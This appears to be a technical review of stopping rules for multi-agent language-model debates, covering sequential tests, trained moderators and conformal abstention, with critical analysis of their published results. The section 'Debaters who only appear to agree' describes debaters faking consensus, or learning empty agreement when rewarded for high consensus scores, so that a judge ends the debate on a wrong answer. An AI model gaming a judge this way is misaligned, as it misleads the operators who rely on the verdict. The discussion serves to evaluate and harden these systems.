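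A score that is more typical of useful convergence raises the sum, and one that is more typical of its absence lowers it. The operator chooses two tolerable error rates: α for accepting convergence that isn't useful, and β for rejecting convergence that is. These set an upper boundary U and a lower boundary L:

U = ln((1 − β)/α)  L = ln(β/(1 − α))

With both rates at 5%, the boundaries U and L are ln 19 and −ln 19, or about 2.94 and −2.94. If the sum reaches U, the debate ends with the majority answer. If it reaches L, the debate ends with a finding of no consensus. Otherwise, the debaters go another round. If the sum has reached neither boundary after eight rounds, the system returns the most common answer.

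### From a score to evidence

Morandi models the scores with Beta distributions, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, a and b:

f(s) = s^(a−1) (1 − s)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

Here B(a, b) is the constant that makes the area under the curve equal to 1, and the mean score is a/(a + b). For simulated debates on MMLU exam questions, f₀ is Beta(3.5, 6), with a mean of 0.37, and f₁ is Beta(6, 3), with a mean of 0.67. The amount that a score adds to the sum is then

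ln[f₁(s)/f₀(s)] = 2.5 ln s − 3 ln(1 − s) − 0.577

Suppose the judge gives a score of 0.60 after round 1. That score is roughly two and a half times as likely with useful convergence as without it, so it adds about 0.90 to the sum. The sum is below the upper boundary of 2.94, so the debate continues. A score of 0.75 in round 2 adds another 2.86, which brings the sum to 3.76. This is above the boundary, so the debate stops.

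A single score can also end the debate. A first score above about 0.76, such as 0.78, which adds 3.34, ends it in round 1. A first score below about 0.27 ends it with no consensus. A score of 0.52 is neutral, so the debate would run to the cap if the judge kept giving it.

### What the error rates guarantee

The guarantee has a short proof. Any sequence of scores that ends at the upper boundary is at least 19 times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. The total probability of these sequences under H₀ is therefore at most 1/19 of their total probability under H₁. Since the total under H₁ can't exceed 1, the chance of ending at the upper boundary under H₀ is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. The same argument works for the lower boundary with the hypotheses swapped.

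Morandi states the limit as 5% for each error rate, which is slightly too strong. According to *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024), these boundaries guarantee only that each error rate stays below 5.3% and that the two add up to no more than 10%. Moving the boundaries to ±3.00, the logarithm of 20, guarantees 5% for each and requires only slightly more evidence before stopping.

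The error rates are usually well below the limit, because the last score tends to push the sum past the boundary rather than exactly onto it. QuantEcon simulated the test with a similar pair of Beta curves and targets of 5% and 10%, and got error rates of 1.2% and 2.2%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Their result applies to boundaries that produce the desired error rates exactly, and the simple formulas above only approximate those boundaries.

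All of this concerns how debates are classified under the two hypotheses. It does not limit how often the final answer is wrong, which depends on how many debates converge usefully and on how "useful" is defined. It also does not cover debates that reach the cap, where the system answers without reaching either boundary.

### Simulated debates

Morandi first simulated debates by drawing scores at random from the assumed curves, without using any language models. With the MMLU pair, the test took an average of 2.38 rounds and classified 98.3% of the simulated debates correctly, while two simpler rules did much worse.

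| Rule | Average rounds | Debates classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 2.38 | 98.3% |
| Stop once a score reaches 0.85 | 6.79 | 79.5% |
| Stop once two successive scores differ by at most 0.05 | 5.14 | 50.1% |

The comparison overstates the test's advantage. Scores average only 0.67 when the simulated debaters converge, so a threshold of 0.85 is badly placed. Under the same curves, splitting the debates at a score of 0.52 after one round would classify about 83% of them correctly, which beats the 0.85 threshold in a fraction of the rounds. The stability rule could not have done well, because every simulated score was an independent draw, and two draws that happen to be close give almost no indication of which curve they came from.

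The test cuts the number of rounds by about half compared with a five-round debate, as Morandi reports, but it also needs a judge call after each round. With three debaters, 2.38 rounds take 9.5 model calls, about 37% fewer than the 15 needed for five rounds without a judge.

The number of rounds depends mostly on how far apart the curves are, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here, that is the average amount that one score adds to the sum when H₁ is true. It is 1.99 for the MMLU pair. When Morandi raised it to 3.80, debates lasted 1.54 rounds on average. At 0.70 they lasted 4.68 rounds, and 14% of them reached the cap. Moderate errors in the curves mattered less. Cutting the parameters of f₁ by 25%, to simulate a judge that scored agreement too low, added about half a round and lowered classification accuracy by 0.4 points.

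### Real debates

For the real runs, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated 200 questions from MMLU and 200 from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. Morandi compared the test with voting after one round and voting after five rounds. Some MMLU answers were unusable, which left 191 to 198 of those questions for each method.

| Benchmark and method | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls | Seconds |
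|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one vote | 99.0% | 1 | 3 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K, five rounds | 99.0% | 5 | 15 | 42.2 |
| GSM8K, sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 | 12.1 |
| MMLU, one vote | 94.4% | 1 | 3 | 12.0 |
| MMLU, five rounds | 93.8% | 5 | 15 | 52.5 |
| MMLU, sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 32.0 | 116.1 |

On GSM8K, the test used 3.7 times fewer calls than five rounds of debate. But the five rounds did no better than a single vote, which used even fewer calls. The test can never use fewer calls than a single vote among the same debaters, because even a debate that stops at once requires a call to the judge.

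The loss of two accuracy points on GSM8K amounts to four questions and could easily be chance. About 98% of the debates stopped after round 1 and took the majority answer, which is almost the same procedure as the single vote, so most of the difference probably comes from the models giving different answers when asked again. Still, the test must have accepted at least two wrong answers as useful convergence, because six final answers were wrong and only about four debates ended without a declared consensus.

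In a typical debate, the question was how many children are in a park with 6 girls and twice as many boys. All three debaters answered 18, the judge gave a score of 1.00, and that one score added 266.7 to the sum, about 90 times the amount needed to stop.

That number depends more on how the program handles a score of exactly 1 than on the debate. Morandi fitted new curves for the real runs, and for GSM8K they were Beta(13.21, 21.25) for wrong answers and Beta(0.55, 0.10) for right ones. Their ratio is infinite at 1, so the program has to replace 1.00 with a slightly smaller number. The formula gives 266.7 if the replacement is 0.999999, but only about 121 if it is 0.999. The debate stops either way. In practice, the rule on GSM8K is to accept the majority answer if the first score is above about 0.67.

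The same curves also mishandle very low scores. Beta(0.55, 0.10) rises steeply near 0 as well as near 1, whereas the curve for wrong answers is concentrated around 0.38, so very low scores also count as evidence of useful convergence. A score of 0.10 adds 5.9, so if the judge reported almost complete disagreement, the test would end the debate and declare consensus. Morandi had rejected a more flexible family of curves because its ratio might not rise steadily with the score, but the ratio of this fitted pair doesn't either. Such low scores were probably rare among three strong models doing school arithmetic, but a production system would need a check for them.

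### Why the MMLU debates ran to the cap

On MMLU, 99.5% of the debates went the full eight rounds. They used more than ten times as many calls as one vote and were no more accurate.

The judge scored agreement, and the debaters agreed whether they were right or wrong. In the debates used for calibration, scores averaged 0.95 where the final answer was wrong and 0.93 where it was right. The two fitted curves, Beta(2.65, 0.14) and Beta(1.26, 0.10), nearly coincide, so each score adds almost nothing:

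ln[f₁(s)/f₀(s)] = −1.39 ln s − 0.04 ln(1 − s) − 0.48

A perfect score, again treating 1.00 as 0.999999, adds about 0.07 to the sum, so eight of them add about 0.6, and stopping takes 2.94. No score can subtract more than about 0.30, so the fitted curves also made it impossible to reach the lower boundary, a finding of no consensus, within eight rounds. Only low scores, which count as evidence of useful convergence here as well, could have ended a debate early. Morandi describes the sum as wandering at random until the cap, which overlooks these limits.

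Morandi attributes the difference between the two benchmarks to the form of the answers. When debaters write out their reasoning to a numerical answer, the judge can compare that reasoning, which may differ even if the answers match. With multiple choice, the judge has less to compare. This explanation is plausible, but agreement isn't reliably informative even when answers are free-form. Shu repeated the experiment on unanimity with 141 competition mathematics problems. One exchange raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts from 1 to 7.

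### Useful as a warning?

Morandi regards the MMLU result as a success of a kind. Because its evidence was worthless, the test "correctly" did not stop, which showed the operator that the judge's score was useless on this task.

The warning is valuable, but it comes from the calibration, before any new debate has begun. The two fitted curves already show the overlap, and Morandi acknowledges this by calling the calibration step the protective signal. Running the test afterwards adds expense but no further warning. The 99.5% cap rate doesn't independently confirm that the scores were uninformative, because it follows almost entirely from the curves Morandi had already fitted. Comparing the scores of the roughly 11 wrong and 180 right debates in the evaluation would provide independent evidence.

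Continuing to the cap was also the wrong response to the warning. Wald's test does not directly account for the cost of a round, so it keeps collecting scores even when they cannot change the decision. An operator who finds two matching curves should drop the test on that task and take a vote after the first round, or find a better signal. Morandi suggests a judge that reads the whole transcript, or one that also uses the probabilities the debaters' models assign to their own words.

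### Forty labelled questions

Morandi fitted each pair of curves on 40 questions with known answers, separate from the 200 used for evaluation. The debates on these 40 questions ran for all eight rounds. Morandi sorted their scores by whether the final answer was right, then chose each curve to match the mean and variance of its group.

At these levels of accuracy, debate should get very few of 40 questions wrong. If it is wrong on about 6% of MMLU questions, the expected number of wrong answers is two or three. On GSM8K, with an error rate of 1%, the expected number is 0.4, and a set of 40 would contain two or more wrong answers only about 6% of the time. Morandi's account of the calibration does not include the number of wrong answers for either benchmark.

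So the GSM8K curve for wrong answers may well describe a single debate. The scores behind it have a standard deviation of only 0.08, compared with 0.28 for the right answers, and scores from successive rounds of one debate would naturally be close together. A second wrong debate in which all three models confidently agreed could have moved the curve much closer to the MMLU pattern. The apparent contrast between GSM8K, where the score works, and MMLU, where it doesn't, may therefore rest on three or four wrong answers in all.

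Morandi recommends labelling 50 to 100 debates for a real deployment and recalibrating whenever the share of debates reaching consensus drifts by more than five percentage points. At 94% accuracy, even 100 debates would include only about six with wrong answers. An operator would do better to keep labelling until there are enough wrong answers. The operator could also look for harder questions, but wrong answers on those may score differently from wrong answers on ordinary questions.

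### A finding of no consensus

Most of the other stopping rules can end a debate only by settling on an answer. This test can also end one without an answer, when it reaches the lower boundary. That saves the remaining rounds when the debaters are making no progress and marks the question for escalation to a person or a stronger model. Morandi's prototype also writes a short report that gives the smallest claim still in dispute, which debaters took which side and how their positions changed, what information might have settled the dispute, and where to send the question next.

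How well this works is mostly unknown. In the simulations, the test declared no consensus in 23% of MMLU debates, 27% of GSM8K debates and 38% of JudgeBench debates. These rates nearly match the shares of unhelpful debates that Morandi assumed (22%, 26% and 38%). In the real runs, no MMLU debate could end this way, and about three GSM8K debates did.

A finding of no consensus also meant different things in the simulations and the real runs. In the simulations, it meant that the debaters were failing to agree. The real runs used curves for right and wrong final answers, so the finding meant that the scores resembled those of debates that end in a wrong answer, and even debaters in complete agreement could receive it.

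When most answers are right, many of these findings will be false alarms. If 9,900 of 10,000 debates end in the right answer and the test makes each kind of error 5% of the time, it flags 95 of the 100 wrong debates and 495 of the right ones. About five in six of the questions sent to a person therefore didn't need checking. The test may still be worthwhile, since the person checks 590 questions instead of 10,000 and catches nearly all the mistakes. But it requires a score that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the judge's scores on MMLU didn't do that.

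### Rounds that repeat one another

Adding the logarithms is correct only if the scores in different rounds are independent under each hypothesis. Scores in a debate are not independent, because debaters mostly stick to what they said before. In Shu's experiment, models changed 11.8% of their verdicts in the first exchange, 0.7% in the second and 0.1% in the third.

Suppose the judge gives a score of 0.65 in the simulated MMLU setting. This adds 1.50 to the sum, which corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1 in favour of useful convergence. If nobody changes position and the judge gives 0.65 again, the sum reaches 2.99 and the debate stops as if the odds were 20 to 1, even though the second score contained no new evidence.

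In the extreme case, where the judge repeats its first score in every round, any first score above about 0.55 reaches the upper boundary by round 8. Under Beta(3.5, 6), 12% of scores are above that point, so the test would accept 12% of the debates that had not usefully converged, more than twice the tolerated 5%. Morandi reports that dependence between rounds weakens the guarantees slightly. The effect in a real debate depends on how strongly the scores are correlated, which an operator can measure on the calibration debates.

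The test is better justified when the observations are separate attempts at a question. *ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used it to decide how many answers to sample from one model before accepting the most common one. The model generates each answer without seeing the others, so a tenth matching answer is a new observation, unlike a tenth round of agreement in a debate.

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) handled sequences whose steps do depend on one another by replacing the sum with an estimate based on all the scores so far. They studied single agents carrying out multi-step tasks, with a second model scoring each step. For each step, they trained a simple classifier on labelled runs to predict from the scores up to that point whether the run would fail. If the second score always repeats the first, the classifier can learn that the second adds no information.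 They set the stopping threshold using the highest value that the evidence of failure reached in each successful run. On one dataset, ending unpromising runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

Their method needs at least 59 successful runs to set a threshold that, with 95% confidence, wrongly stops no more than 5% of successful runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With fewer, it sets an infinite threshold and never stops a run. In a debate, accepting a wrong answer is the more worrying error, and the same guarantee against it would take 59 debates that ended in a wrong answer. At the MMLU error rate of 6%, an operator would have to label about 1,000 debates to find that many, and more to train the classifiers.

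### Debaters who only appear to agree

Morandi warns that a debater could defeat the test by making a wrong answer look like a consensus. The judge would give a high score, and the debate would end before anyone examined the answer. Morandi didn't test this, but the GSM8K calibration suggests that it would be easy. One score above 0.67 is enough to end the debate, so a debater would have to fake agreement for only one round.

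Training could produce this behaviour unintentionally. If developers reward debaters for high consensus scores, the debaters will learn whatever raises the score, including empty agreement. Morandi therefore advises against training the debaters and the judge on the same objective. For developers who do so anyway, Morandi recommends regularly comparing the judge's scores with known answers.

Debaters with no incentive to deceive also conform to their peers. *The Cost of Consensus* attributes this largely to training on human preferences, which tends to penalise confrontation and dissent. Judges have a similar weakness, according to *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), and can favour confident or polished responses despite serious errors. A calibration set made with the same debaters would include some of this false agreement, which would move the curves closer together, as happened on MMLU.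 The set would not protect against a debater that became more agreeable after calibration.

A check on the answer itself is harder to fool, but it has to be done early to help. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its test cases and used the result to replace one of the seven models' votes, trying each model in turn. This can change the verdict only when the vote is split four to three. The swaps corrected the majority verdict on two programs and made none wrong when done before the models had seen one another's verdicts, but they changed no majority verdicts after one exchange.

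## A moderator trained to stop and to decide

Morandi used labelled debates to calibrate a formula, but an operator can also use them to train the judge. In Meta-Moderator, published in August 2026, Hu and colleagues trained a small language model both to end a debate and to give the verdict. They objected that stability rules and similar checks rely on hand-picked signals and thresholds rather than on a policy trained to produce right answers.

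### One round at a time

After each round, the moderator receives the question and the debaters' latest responses, but not the earlier rounds. It must either continue the debate or stop it and give a final answer. The prompt forbids explanations, so the moderator decides without writing out any reasoning. If it hasn't stopped the debate by the round cap, a different prompt requires it to give a final answer.

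To make the training data, Hu and colleagues took 500 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU and had copies of Llama-3.1-8B debate them up to the cap. Each training example contains the question and two debaters' responses from a single round of these debates. A hidden label, used only to calculate the reward, records whether either debater has the right answer.

Training uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same input. The moderator produces eight replies to each example. Training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely, limiting how far one update can change the probabilities. If four replies get 3 points, two get 2 and two get 1, the average is 2.25, so only the four best become more likely. If all eight get the same reward, the example has no effect.

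The reward has three parts, each worth up to one point. The moderator earns one point for a valid format and another for a correct final answer. It earns the third for stopping when a debater has the correct answer, or for continuing when none has.

| Moderator's reply | A debater has the right answer | No debater has it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with the right answer | 3 | 2 |
| Stops with a wrong answer | 2 | 1 |
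| Stops without giving an answer | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Continues | 1 | 2 |

### What the reward encourages

This reward encourages the moderator to stop once a right answer has appeared. It also favours stopping on fairly weak evidence. Let q be the probability that a debater has the right answer, and a the chance that the moderator picks it if so. Leaving aside the rare case where the moderator finds a right answer that no debater gave, stopping earns 1 + q(1 + a) on average and continuing earns 2 − q. Stopping therefore earns more whenever

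q > 1/(2 + a)

The threshold is one third for a moderator that always recognises the right answer and 0.4 for one that picks it half the time.

The reward does not depend on what the next round would bring. Suppose q is 0.4 and the moderator would pick the right answer nine times in ten. Stopping earns 1.76 and continuing earns 1.60, so training favours an immediate verdict that is right only 36% of the time, even if another round would raise that figure to 60%.

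The reward can also prolong a hopeless debate. If both debaters share a mistake that they will never correct, continuing earns 2 points in every round and stopping earns 1, so training favours continuing to the cap. The reward has no explicit penalty for extra rounds. In the earlier example of 100 questions, it would favour another round on all 20 wrong answers, although 14 of them stayed wrong through round 2.

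*TUMIX* (2025) is a system in which tool-using models refine one another's answers. Its stated rule is to weigh the expected gain from another round against the computation required, but it prompts a language model to decide when to stop, after a minimum of two rounds, rather than training one to estimate that gain. Stopping when the majority answer had settled, or when the models were confident, gave worse results.

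### Results on five benchmarks

Hu and colleagues tested the moderator with two debaters and a maximum of five rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with Llama-3.1-8B as debaters and moderator, then with Qwen-2.5-7B. AMC and MATH500 contain competition mathematics problems. The training data did not include either of them or StrategyQA.

| Method | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
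|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, step by step | 83.4 / 90.2 | 16.9 / 21.7 | 33.6 / 15.4 | 67.4 / 70.0 | 62.6 / 61.2 |
| Majority vote | 79.0 / 90.8 | 25.2 / 26.5 | 27.8 / 14.4 | 66.4 / 67.2 | 61.8 / 68.8 |
| Consensus | 81.8 / 90.6 | 22.9 / 26.5 | 27.2 / 14.4 | 69.8 / 67.2 | 64.0 / 68.8 |
| Prompted judge | 80.0 / 90.8 | 25.3 / 43.4 | 33.6 / 19.0 | 63.0 / 67.4 | 62.0 / 69.8 |
| Untrained moderator | 79.8 / 90.8 | 19.3 / 39.8 | 33.8 / 13.8 | 68.8 / 67.6 | 61.6 / 70.6 |
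| Trained moderator | 83.8 / 91.2 | 27.7 / 43.0 | 35.8 / 29.4 | 72.0 / 70.4 | 67.2 / 69.8 |

With Llama, the trained moderator had the highest score on every benchmark. On MMLU, it got 26 more of the 500 questions right than the prompted judge. With Qwen, it led on three benchmarks. It tied with the prompted judge on MMLU, where the untrained moderator scored slightly higher than both, and it scored just below the judge on AMC.

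The AMC comparisons are too small to settle much. The test has 83 questions, so the trained Llama moderator leads the prompted judge by only two questions. With Qwen, the trained moderator trails by less than one question, and the published score of 42.96% doesn't correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 83. Majority vote is also a weak baseline with two debaters, because it can't break ties.

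The largest gain, on MATH500 with Qwen, may overstate how well the moderator chooses. In the same tests, Qwen-3-30B reasoning step by step scored 37.8% on MATH500, below the 44.0% of the older and smaller Qwen-2.5-14B. That suggests the automatic scoring rejected some right answers because of how the models wrote them. If so, a moderator that restated an answer in an accepted form would score higher without choosing better answers.

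Hu and colleagues also trained a single Llama model with GRPO, to check whether the training alone explained the gains. It scored 62.8% on MMLU, below the moderator's 67.2%. But they trained it with a plain prompt, and it scored 4.6% on MATH500, compared with 33.6% for an untrained model told to reason step by step. A fairer comparison would have used the step-by-step prompt in training.

### Available answers and missed answers

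A debate can fail because nobody proposes the right answer, or because the moderator misses it. Hu and colleagues counted both kinds of failure for the Llama moderator. The right answer is "available" if any debater gave it before the debate stopped, and "missed" if it was available but the final verdict was wrong.

| Benchmark | Untrained: available | Missed | Verdicts right | Trained: available | Missed | Verdicts right |
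|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 432 | 33 | 399 | 431 | 12 | 419 |
| AMC | 21 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 1 | 23 |
| MATH500 | 180 | 25 | 169 | 187 | 8 | 179 |
| StrategyQA | 386 | 42 | 344 | 369 | 9 | 360 |
| MMLU | 385 | 77 | 308 | 351 | 15 | 336 |

On MMLU, the right answer was available to the untrained moderator on 385 of 500 questions. It missed 77 of these, which left 308 right verdicts, or 61.6%. After training, the right answer was available on only 351 questions, but the moderator missed only 15, so 336 verdicts were right, or 67.2%. The right answer was available on 34 fewer questions after training, but the moderator missed 62 fewer, for a net gain of 28 right verdicts.

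Earlier stopping probably explains much of the lower availability, since the debaters have fewer rounds in which to propose the right answer. Training also reduced missed answers, which more than offset this loss. Hu and colleagues attribute the reduction to more reliable final decisions.

However, some of that improvement may come from better timing. The moderator receives only the latest round, so if a debater gives the right answer in round 1 and drops it by round 4, a moderator that stops in round 4 can't choose it, but this still counts as a missed answer. In a published example, both debaters began with the right option, "friendship". The untrained moderator let the debate continue, one debater switched to "luxury" by process of elimination, and the moderator then chose "luxury". The trained moderator stopped earlier and got the question right. Counting a miss only when the right answer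 is present in the final round would separate bad choices from late stops.

The untrained rows for AMC and MATH500 also contain 17 more right verdicts than subtraction allows. The moderator may have worked out those answers itself, or the answer-extraction program may have missed a debater's correct answer.

### Training only one of the two decisions

Hu and colleagues separated the two decisions by replacing half of the trained moderator with a simpler substitute. All the scores below are for Llama.

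| Stopping | Adjudication | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always three rounds | Trained | 81.8 | 24.1 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Trained | Majority vote | 79.4 | 24.1 | 29.4 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
| Trained | Prompted judge | 80.4 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 66.8 | 62.2 |
| Trained | Trained | 83.8 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 |

Trained stopping improved accuracy only slightly or not at all on most benchmarks when the prompted judge still chose the answer. Compared with that judge's ordinary debates, accuracy rose by 3.8 points on StrategyQA, but by only 0.4 on GSM8K and 0.2 on MMLU, and it did not change on MATH500. When the trained moderator also chose the answer, MMLU accuracy rose by another 5.0 points.

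But trained adjudication scored 3.6 points lower on MMLU and 10 points lower on StrategyQA when the debate was fixed at three rounds than when the moderator could choose when to stop. Some debaters may have abandoned right answers by round 3, as in the "friendship" example. The prompt may also have contributed, because the moderator was trained only with the prompt that lets it continue the debate, and a forced verdict uses a different one. Hu and colleagues did not test trained adjudication on the opening answers alone, which would show how much of the gain depends on adaptive stopping.

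### Rounds, tokens and the cost of training

The untrained moderator often used nearly all five rounds. After training, it used substantially fewer, with more rounds on harder benchmarks than on easier ones. The token counts, which include the moderator's own calls, only partly match this pattern.

| Average tokens per question, Llama | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
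| One model, step by step | 336 | 614 | 516 | 354 | 485 |
| Prompted judge | 9,402 | 15,335 | 14,399 | 14,615 | 11,084 |
| Untrained moderator | 12,330 | 8,598 | 10,061 | 7,009 | 22,351 |
| Trained moderator | 3,522 | 12,802 | 10,669 | 4,192 | 4,018 |

Training cut token use by 82% on MMLU but raised it by 49% on AMC and 6% on MATH500. Hu and colleagues say that debates took fewer rounds across the benchmarks. If so, responses on AMC and MATH500 must have become longer. If debates on those two took more rounds instead, that is what we would expect from the reward, which taught the moderator to continue when no right answer had appeared, whether or not one was likely to appear later. No right answer appeared in 59 of the 83 AMC debates.

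The trained moderator used fewer tokens than the prompted judge on every benchmark. Generating its training debates took 11.25 million tokens. It saved about 7,100 tokens per MMLU question, so it would make up for those tokens after roughly 1,600 questions, not counting the training itself. But even the shorter debates used far more tokens than a single model. On GSM8K, the trained moderator used ten times as many tokens as one model reasoning step by step, and got two more questions right out of 500.

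### Other debaters and other moderators

The policy mostly carried over to three debaters, although it was trained on responses from two. It scored 83.8% on GSM8K, 35.6% on MATH500 and 66.0% on MMLU, beating the best other method on each by 2.2 to 4.8 points. On StrategyQA, its lead over consensus shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6 points, a difference of three questions. On AMC, it answered one fewer question correctly than the prompted judge.

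A smaller moderator, Llama-3.2-3B, could also moderate debates between the 8B models on the easier benchmarks, where it beat a prompted judge of the same size by 3.8 points on GSM8K, 6.4 on StrategyQA and 2.8 on MMLU. On competition mathematics it did worse than that judge, by three questions on AMC and eight on MATH500. A moderator that writes no reasoning probably has trouble choosing between two long solutions it could not have produced itself.

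The moderator had mixed results with stronger debaters. When the trained Llama-3.1-8B moderator oversaw two copies of Qwen-2.5-14B, it scored within two questions of the best alternative on every benchmark. Training raised its MATH500 score from 52.2% to 56.0%, but stopping at consensus already scored 55.6%. With Qwen-3-30B debaters, it scored 59.6% on MATH500, compared with 47.4% for the untrained moderator, but the doubts about answer scoring apply here too. Current frontier systems are far stronger than all these models and would leave few GSM8K errors for any moderator to correct.

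### Putting a price on another step

*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a central model to choose which agent works next, or to end the task by choosing a "terminator". The model's reward is the correctness of the result minus a penalty for computation, which is larger for later steps. During training, teams of large models came to use fewer agents per task. Teams of small models did not, and saved tokens mainly by choosing agents that use fewer tokens. Dang and colleagues explain that strong agents can finish early without losing quality, while weak ones need the longer process.

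The May 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no method that directly trained the decision to stop, and proposed adding a stop action with a reward that accounts for cost. The terminator already comes close to this, although the survey classed its system as learning whom to delegate to. Other work trains related decisions. *iMAD* (2025) trains a classifier to decide whether to start a debate. In *Learning to Deliberate*, Yang and Thomason (2025) train each debater to keep its answer, refine it or concede, but the debates normally run for a fixed three rounds.

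A small penalty in the reward can cause trouble in GRPO, which ordinarily divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt succeeds and the penalties differ only slightly, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns a negligible difference into a strong training signal. *Learning What to Retain* (Rajib, Zheng and Lou, 2026) therefore omits the division when training a controller that decides after each step whether a team of agents has gathered enough to answer. Hu and colleagues keep the division, but it causes them less trouble because their rewards differ by at least half a point.

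Setting the penalty for delay also needs care. In *Learning Adaptive Deliberation Control for Reliable Recognition with Multi-Agent Language Models*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right final answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.01 for each step. They also discounted later rewards by 5% a step. If we ignore the other parts of their reward, when an answer is 90% likely to be right, another step is worthwhile only if it raises that chance to about 93%. But when an answer is less than 40% likely to be right, delay increases the discounted return even if the chance stays the same, because it postpones an expected loss.

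The reward also increases when agreement rises, which could encourage consensus on wrong answers. The trained system scored about 3 points more than one with fixed controls, but it had to run for at least two rounds, whereas the fixed system could stop after one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The trained system typically used 14 to 19 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

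In *ECMR* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the same team gave a second model a veto over stopping. A controller chooses among seven actions, including challenging an answer, checking it and stopping. The second model estimates the risk that the debaters have settled on an answer without independent support, and blocks stopping if that risk is 20% or more. Removing the veto lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and shortened debates by half a round on average. The full system reached 84.9% accuracy across medical, legal and financial questions, and had the largest token budget of the eight methods compared.

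The ECMR figures should be read with caution. A fixed schedule scored 80.2% in the main comparison, but an apparently similar schedule scored about 74% in the ablation. The release doesn't include a complete file of predictions, and its documentation describes some values as "constraint-harmonized registration corrections".

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, trained a stopping rule on the reasoning of a single agent. They recorded which action the agent would take if its reasoning stopped at each of many checkpoints, so they knew the result of stopping at each one. The rule earns a reward of γᵗ for stopping at checkpoint t if the action matches the one chosen after full reasoning, and nothing otherwise. With γ at 0.99, waiting for one more checkpoint is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a match from, say, 80% to at least 80.8%.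 On a simulated shopping task, the rule reduced reasoning tokens by 42% and lowered the success rate from 43.0% to 42.8%. Users can change γ without retraining the rule.

The same approach could work for debates. Hu and colleagues already had their training debates recorded up to the cap, so they could have taken a verdict after every round and scored each possible stop as 1 for a correct verdict or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for each extra round. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per round and the verdicts after five rounds are wrong, right, right, wrong and wrong. Stopping after round 1 scores 0, after round 2 it scores 0.95, and after round 5 it scores −0.20. If every verdict is wrong, stopping after round 1 is best, whereas the Meta-Moderator reward would favour continuing to the cap for as long as no debater had the right answer. The scores would need updating during training, because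 which stops are worthwhile changes as the moderator gets better at choosing answers.

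## Answering only when one option remains plausible, and otherwise asking a person

Morandi's test could end a debate without an answer, but on exam questions its scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones. *From Debate to Decision*, by Mengdie Wang, Haochen Xie and colleagues (April 2026), makes declining to answer central to its rule. Its method, Conformal Social Choice, keeps a set of answers that are still plausible, answers automatically only when the set contains a single option, and otherwise passes the question to a person. This gives the operator a third choice besides stopping with an answer or running another round.

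### From stated probabilities to a set of answers

In each round, every debater gives a probability for every option, and the method takes the plain average. It then keeps every option whose average reaches a threshold, which the operator sets using questions with known answers. For each of these n questions, the operator runs the debate and calculates a score,

s = 1 − P(right answer)

where P is the debaters' average probability. A high score means that they gave the right answer little chance. Let α be the tolerated error rate, and let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. On a new question, an option stays in the set if its average probability is at least 1 − q.

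With 99 labelled questions and α at 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.60, the threshold is 0.40.

| Two highest averages | Options in the set | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.23 | One | The system answers |
| 0.47 and 0.42 | Two | A person chooses, with both options marked as plausible |
| 0.38 and 0.35 | None | A person reviews the whole question |

The second case can arise even when the debaters agree. Suppose three debaters give the first option 0.50, 0.46 and 0.45, and the second 0.40, 0.44 and 0.42. All three prefer the first option, so a unanimity rule would accept it. But the averages are 0.47 and 0.42, so the question goes to a person.

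The method is a form of split conformal prediction. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the debaters' probabilities are poorly calibrated, because the threshold comes from the scores on the labelled questions.

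### How often unanimous debaters were wrong

The debaters were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, all released in 2025. They debated for four rounds, counting their opening answers as the first. The main experiment used 8,312 ten-option questions from eight domains of MMLU-Pro, half to set the thresholds and half to test them. Each domain and each round had its own threshold. Wang, Xie and colleagues also used two four-option benchmarks, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

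Debate raised majority-vote accuracy in every domain, from 67.6% to 80.0% in engineering but only from 81.5% to 82.3% in psychology. However, when the debaters initially disagreed, as they did on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, they unanimously agreed on a wrong answer by the last round in 469 cases (23.9%). The share was 34.8% in law and 12.1% in mathematics. In more than half of the 469 cases, they had already agreed on a wrong answer after one exchange. These counts don't show how many of the questions a vote on the opening answers would have got right.

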